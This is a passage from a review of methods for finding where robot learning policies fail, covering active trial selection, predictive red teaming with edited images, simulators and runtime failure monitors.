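Choosing trials this way typically took 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 to match the best accuracy of random testing. At a minute per trial, that saves at most 40 minutes per task. Liao and colleagues call random testing a strong baseline and expect a larger advantage over it with more factors, but they did not test this. They replayed recorded results instead of running new trials, with only one result per setting. They assumed chance hardly affected these results because the policy had behaved consistently when they repeated some settings.

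The object's position mattered most, then the camera, then the table height. This ranking depends on the size of the changes, which were about six inches for the object, two and a half feet for the camera and one inch for the table. When several factors changed, the losses roughly added up. If one change lowers the score by 20% and another lowers it by 50%, both together leave 30% of the original score, less than the 40% that would remain if the effects were independent. This fits Fei and colleagues' finding that pairs of changes hurt more than they would if their effects were independent.

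Some trials also take longer to set up than others. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, choose both which policy to test and on which task, and rank the options by

$$\frac{\text{expected information}}{\lambda\times\text{cost of switching tasks}+1}.$$

If a trial on a new task would give 0.3 units of information but has a weighted switching cost of 2, it scores 0.1, so a trial on the current task that gives only 0.15 units is the better choice. On recorded results from real and simulated robots, the method estimated average performance more accurately than choosing trials at random for the same cost, but it was only slightly better at predicting the full spread of outcomes. Anwar and colleagues add that finding the worst tasks would require a different way of choosing trials.

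### Predicting failures from edited images

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, try to do without trials under changed conditions. They predict one success rate for each listed change, which amounts to a coarse map. Their method starts from images the robot recorded in normal conditions:

1. Describe a change in words, such as a person standing close to the table, and have an image-editing model apply it to a recorded image. The model makes four versions. A second model picks the best one, or discards them all if none shows the change correctly.
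2. Feed the edited image to the policy network and compare its internal representation with those of the training images. The distance to the nearest ones measures how unfamiliar the scene is to this particular policy.
3. Flag the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of flagged normal images equals the policy's failure rate in normal conditions, which was about 35%.
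4. Predict a success rate equal to the share of edited images without a flag. If 80 of 100 images get a flag, the prediction is 20%.

They tested this on two grasping policies trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. One was a standard diffusion policy, and the other combined diffusion with a motion planner. The twelve changes were three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. They measured the true success rates in more than 500 trials on the real robot, with at least 20 for each change and policy.

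| | Policy with motion planner | Standard diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the predicted success rate | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real success rates (1 is perfect) | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would degrade the policy with the planner far more than having a person nearby would. The policy's real success rate fell from about 65% to 10% at the new height and hardly changed with the person nearby.

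Majumdar and colleagues consider both errors roughly within the noise of 20 trials. A success rate measured in 20 trials is off by up to 9 points on average, so chance could explain most of the 10-point error but only about half of the 19-point one. Part of the error comes from treating unfamiliar scenes as failures. When the researchers used about 20 real images of each change instead of edited ones, the errors were 20 and 21 points, though having fewer images also made these predictions noisier.

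The researchers used the predictions to choose new training data. They collected about an hour of demonstrations under each of the three changes predicted to harm the policy with the planner most: blue light, a blue table and the new table height. After further training, success was two to seven times as high as before under these changes, and two to five times as high under the other colours of light and table. Because the comparison is with the policy before this training, any varied data might have produced some of the gain.

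Collecting data where a policy performs worst does not always improve it most. Liao and colleagues trained their cup policy further on demonstrations from settings where it had failed in tests, and its average score (out of 3) rose by 0.61. The score rose by only 0.45 when they used the same number of settings chosen because the fitted model confidently predicted failure, although the policy had done worse at those settings. Demonstrations from the observed failures helped more at other settings.

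Predictive red teaming suits offline learning because it uses recorded images and needs no simulator. But it can detect only changes that a camera would show at the start of a run, so it misses a weak motor or a heavier object that looks the same. The image edits are also imperfect. For example, changing the colour of the light does not change the shadows, and an added object may have different shapes in the robot's two camera views.

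### When a map is worth making

People who call for characterising policies are right to assume that exhaustive testing is impossible, but not everyone needs to know exactly where a policy fails. Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy in familiar conditions can estimate its failure rate with a few hundred random trials.

A map is useful when the mix of conditions may change. By Kim's formula, at a friction of 0.8 the arm succeeds with 76% of 0.2 kg objects and 49% of 1 kg objects. Its overall success rate is therefore 74% if nine in ten objects are light and 51% if nine in ten are heavy. A success rate measured with the first mix would be wrong for the second, but both can be calculated from the same map. The owner can also use the map to identify which loads to keep away from the robot.

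Most of the methods also assume that someone has listed the relevant factors. A map of friction and mass would not have revealed that new colours make the robot-hand policy VRL3 fail. Predictive red teaming makes a longer list practical, since adding a visible factor takes only a sentence and some computing. Majumdar and colleagues suggest extending the list in rounds by adding factors similar to those predicted to hurt performance. This could lead from a blue light to a yellow one, but it would miss factors that aren't visible, such as a worn gear.

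### Where the trials come from

Kim's 30,000 trials and RADIUM's search need a simulator, and MOSAIC needs exact equations. Many people who choose offline learning have neither. Anyone who has either could train the policy on the changes directly, which weakens the case for offline learning.

Testing can take far less experience than training. A hundred of Liao and colleagues' trials take under two hours on a real arm, whereas Ayabe and colleagues' policies practised with faulty motors for a million steps. But mapping a boundary means causing failures on purpose, which is acceptable for an arm that may miss a block but not for a walking robot that breaks when it falls or a system that sets drug doses.

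A simulator that is too crude for training may still be good enough to guide testing. Dawson and colleagues' simulator gave a badly wrong failure rate, but they used it to find crashes that also happened on the real car. Kim expects simulation to show correctly which factors cause failure, even if the exact thresholds differ, and plans to check this with 500 trials on a real Franka arm. If Kim is right, an engineer could use a few real trials to correct a simulated failure boundary instead of searching for the real one from scratch.

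Learned simulators might fill the gap, since model-based offline methods already learn one from the recordings, but they can vary only what varies in those recordings. Güzel and colleagues found that a model trained on 200 game levels can generate further levels. If a model is trained on a runner of one mass, however, it has no input for mass and no data on the effect of a heavier body. An engineer can add the missing physics by hand, but then the map is only as accurate as that addition.

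A simulator can also draw on outside knowledge. The image editor in predictive red teaming can render blue light because it learned from many pictures outside the robot's recordings. But it renders only a single moment, so it cannot show what happens after the robot moves. Other researchers rebuild real scenes in a simulator. Liao and colleagues describe the agreement between such simulations and reality as promising, but they still regard real trials as the standard because the simulated images look different from real ones.

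### When the policy changes

A map describes one trained policy on one robot. Kim ran scripted controllers on three suction-gripper arms from the same maker and got success rates of 9.6%, 61.6% and 74.3%. Kim attributes much of the difference to reach, because the task was at the edge of the smallest arm's range.

Retraining a policy can also make a map of where it fails out of date. After Liao and colleagues added demonstrations, their policies improved overall but got worse at a few settings. An engineer would therefore have to recheck where a policy fails each time it is retrained.

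Claims about a training method require maps of where several policies fail. At a hundred one-minute trials per map, ten maps would take about 17 hours on a real arm. An old map could shorten the work by showing where to look first. Liao and colleagues suggest a similar idea, adapting a fitted model from one task to another, but they have not tried it.

### Warnings during deployment

Monitoring a policy while it works can reveal changes that nobody listed. Kim's system compares the success rate over the last 100 cycles with the earlier rate and warns the operator when it has dropped by 5%. If that means 5 percentage points, a robot with a steady success rate of 92% would trigger a false warning in about 6% of separate 100-cycle windows. The system also detects a real drop only after several extra failures, which may be acceptable if the failures are dropped boxes but not if they are injuries.

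Other monitors try to warn before a run fails. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* predicts failure from a combination of observations unlike the training data and high uncertainty about the next few actions. *SAFECAST* (2026) develops failure detectors for vision-language-action policies. Unlike a map, such a monitor doesn't need to identify the cause, so it could react to a dirty lens or to strange movements from a worn joint even if no one had thought to test either.

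But a buyer can't learn from a monitor beforehand whether the robot will do the job. A monitor that stops the robot in every unfamiliar scene may keep it safe but make it useless. Its alarm threshold also needs testing, because a change in the environment can affect the monitor as well as the policy. For example, if a sensor drifts, every reading may look normal while the robot heads for a wall. And a warning helps only if the robot can respond safely. An arm can usually stop, but a running robot warned in mid-stride may fall anyway.
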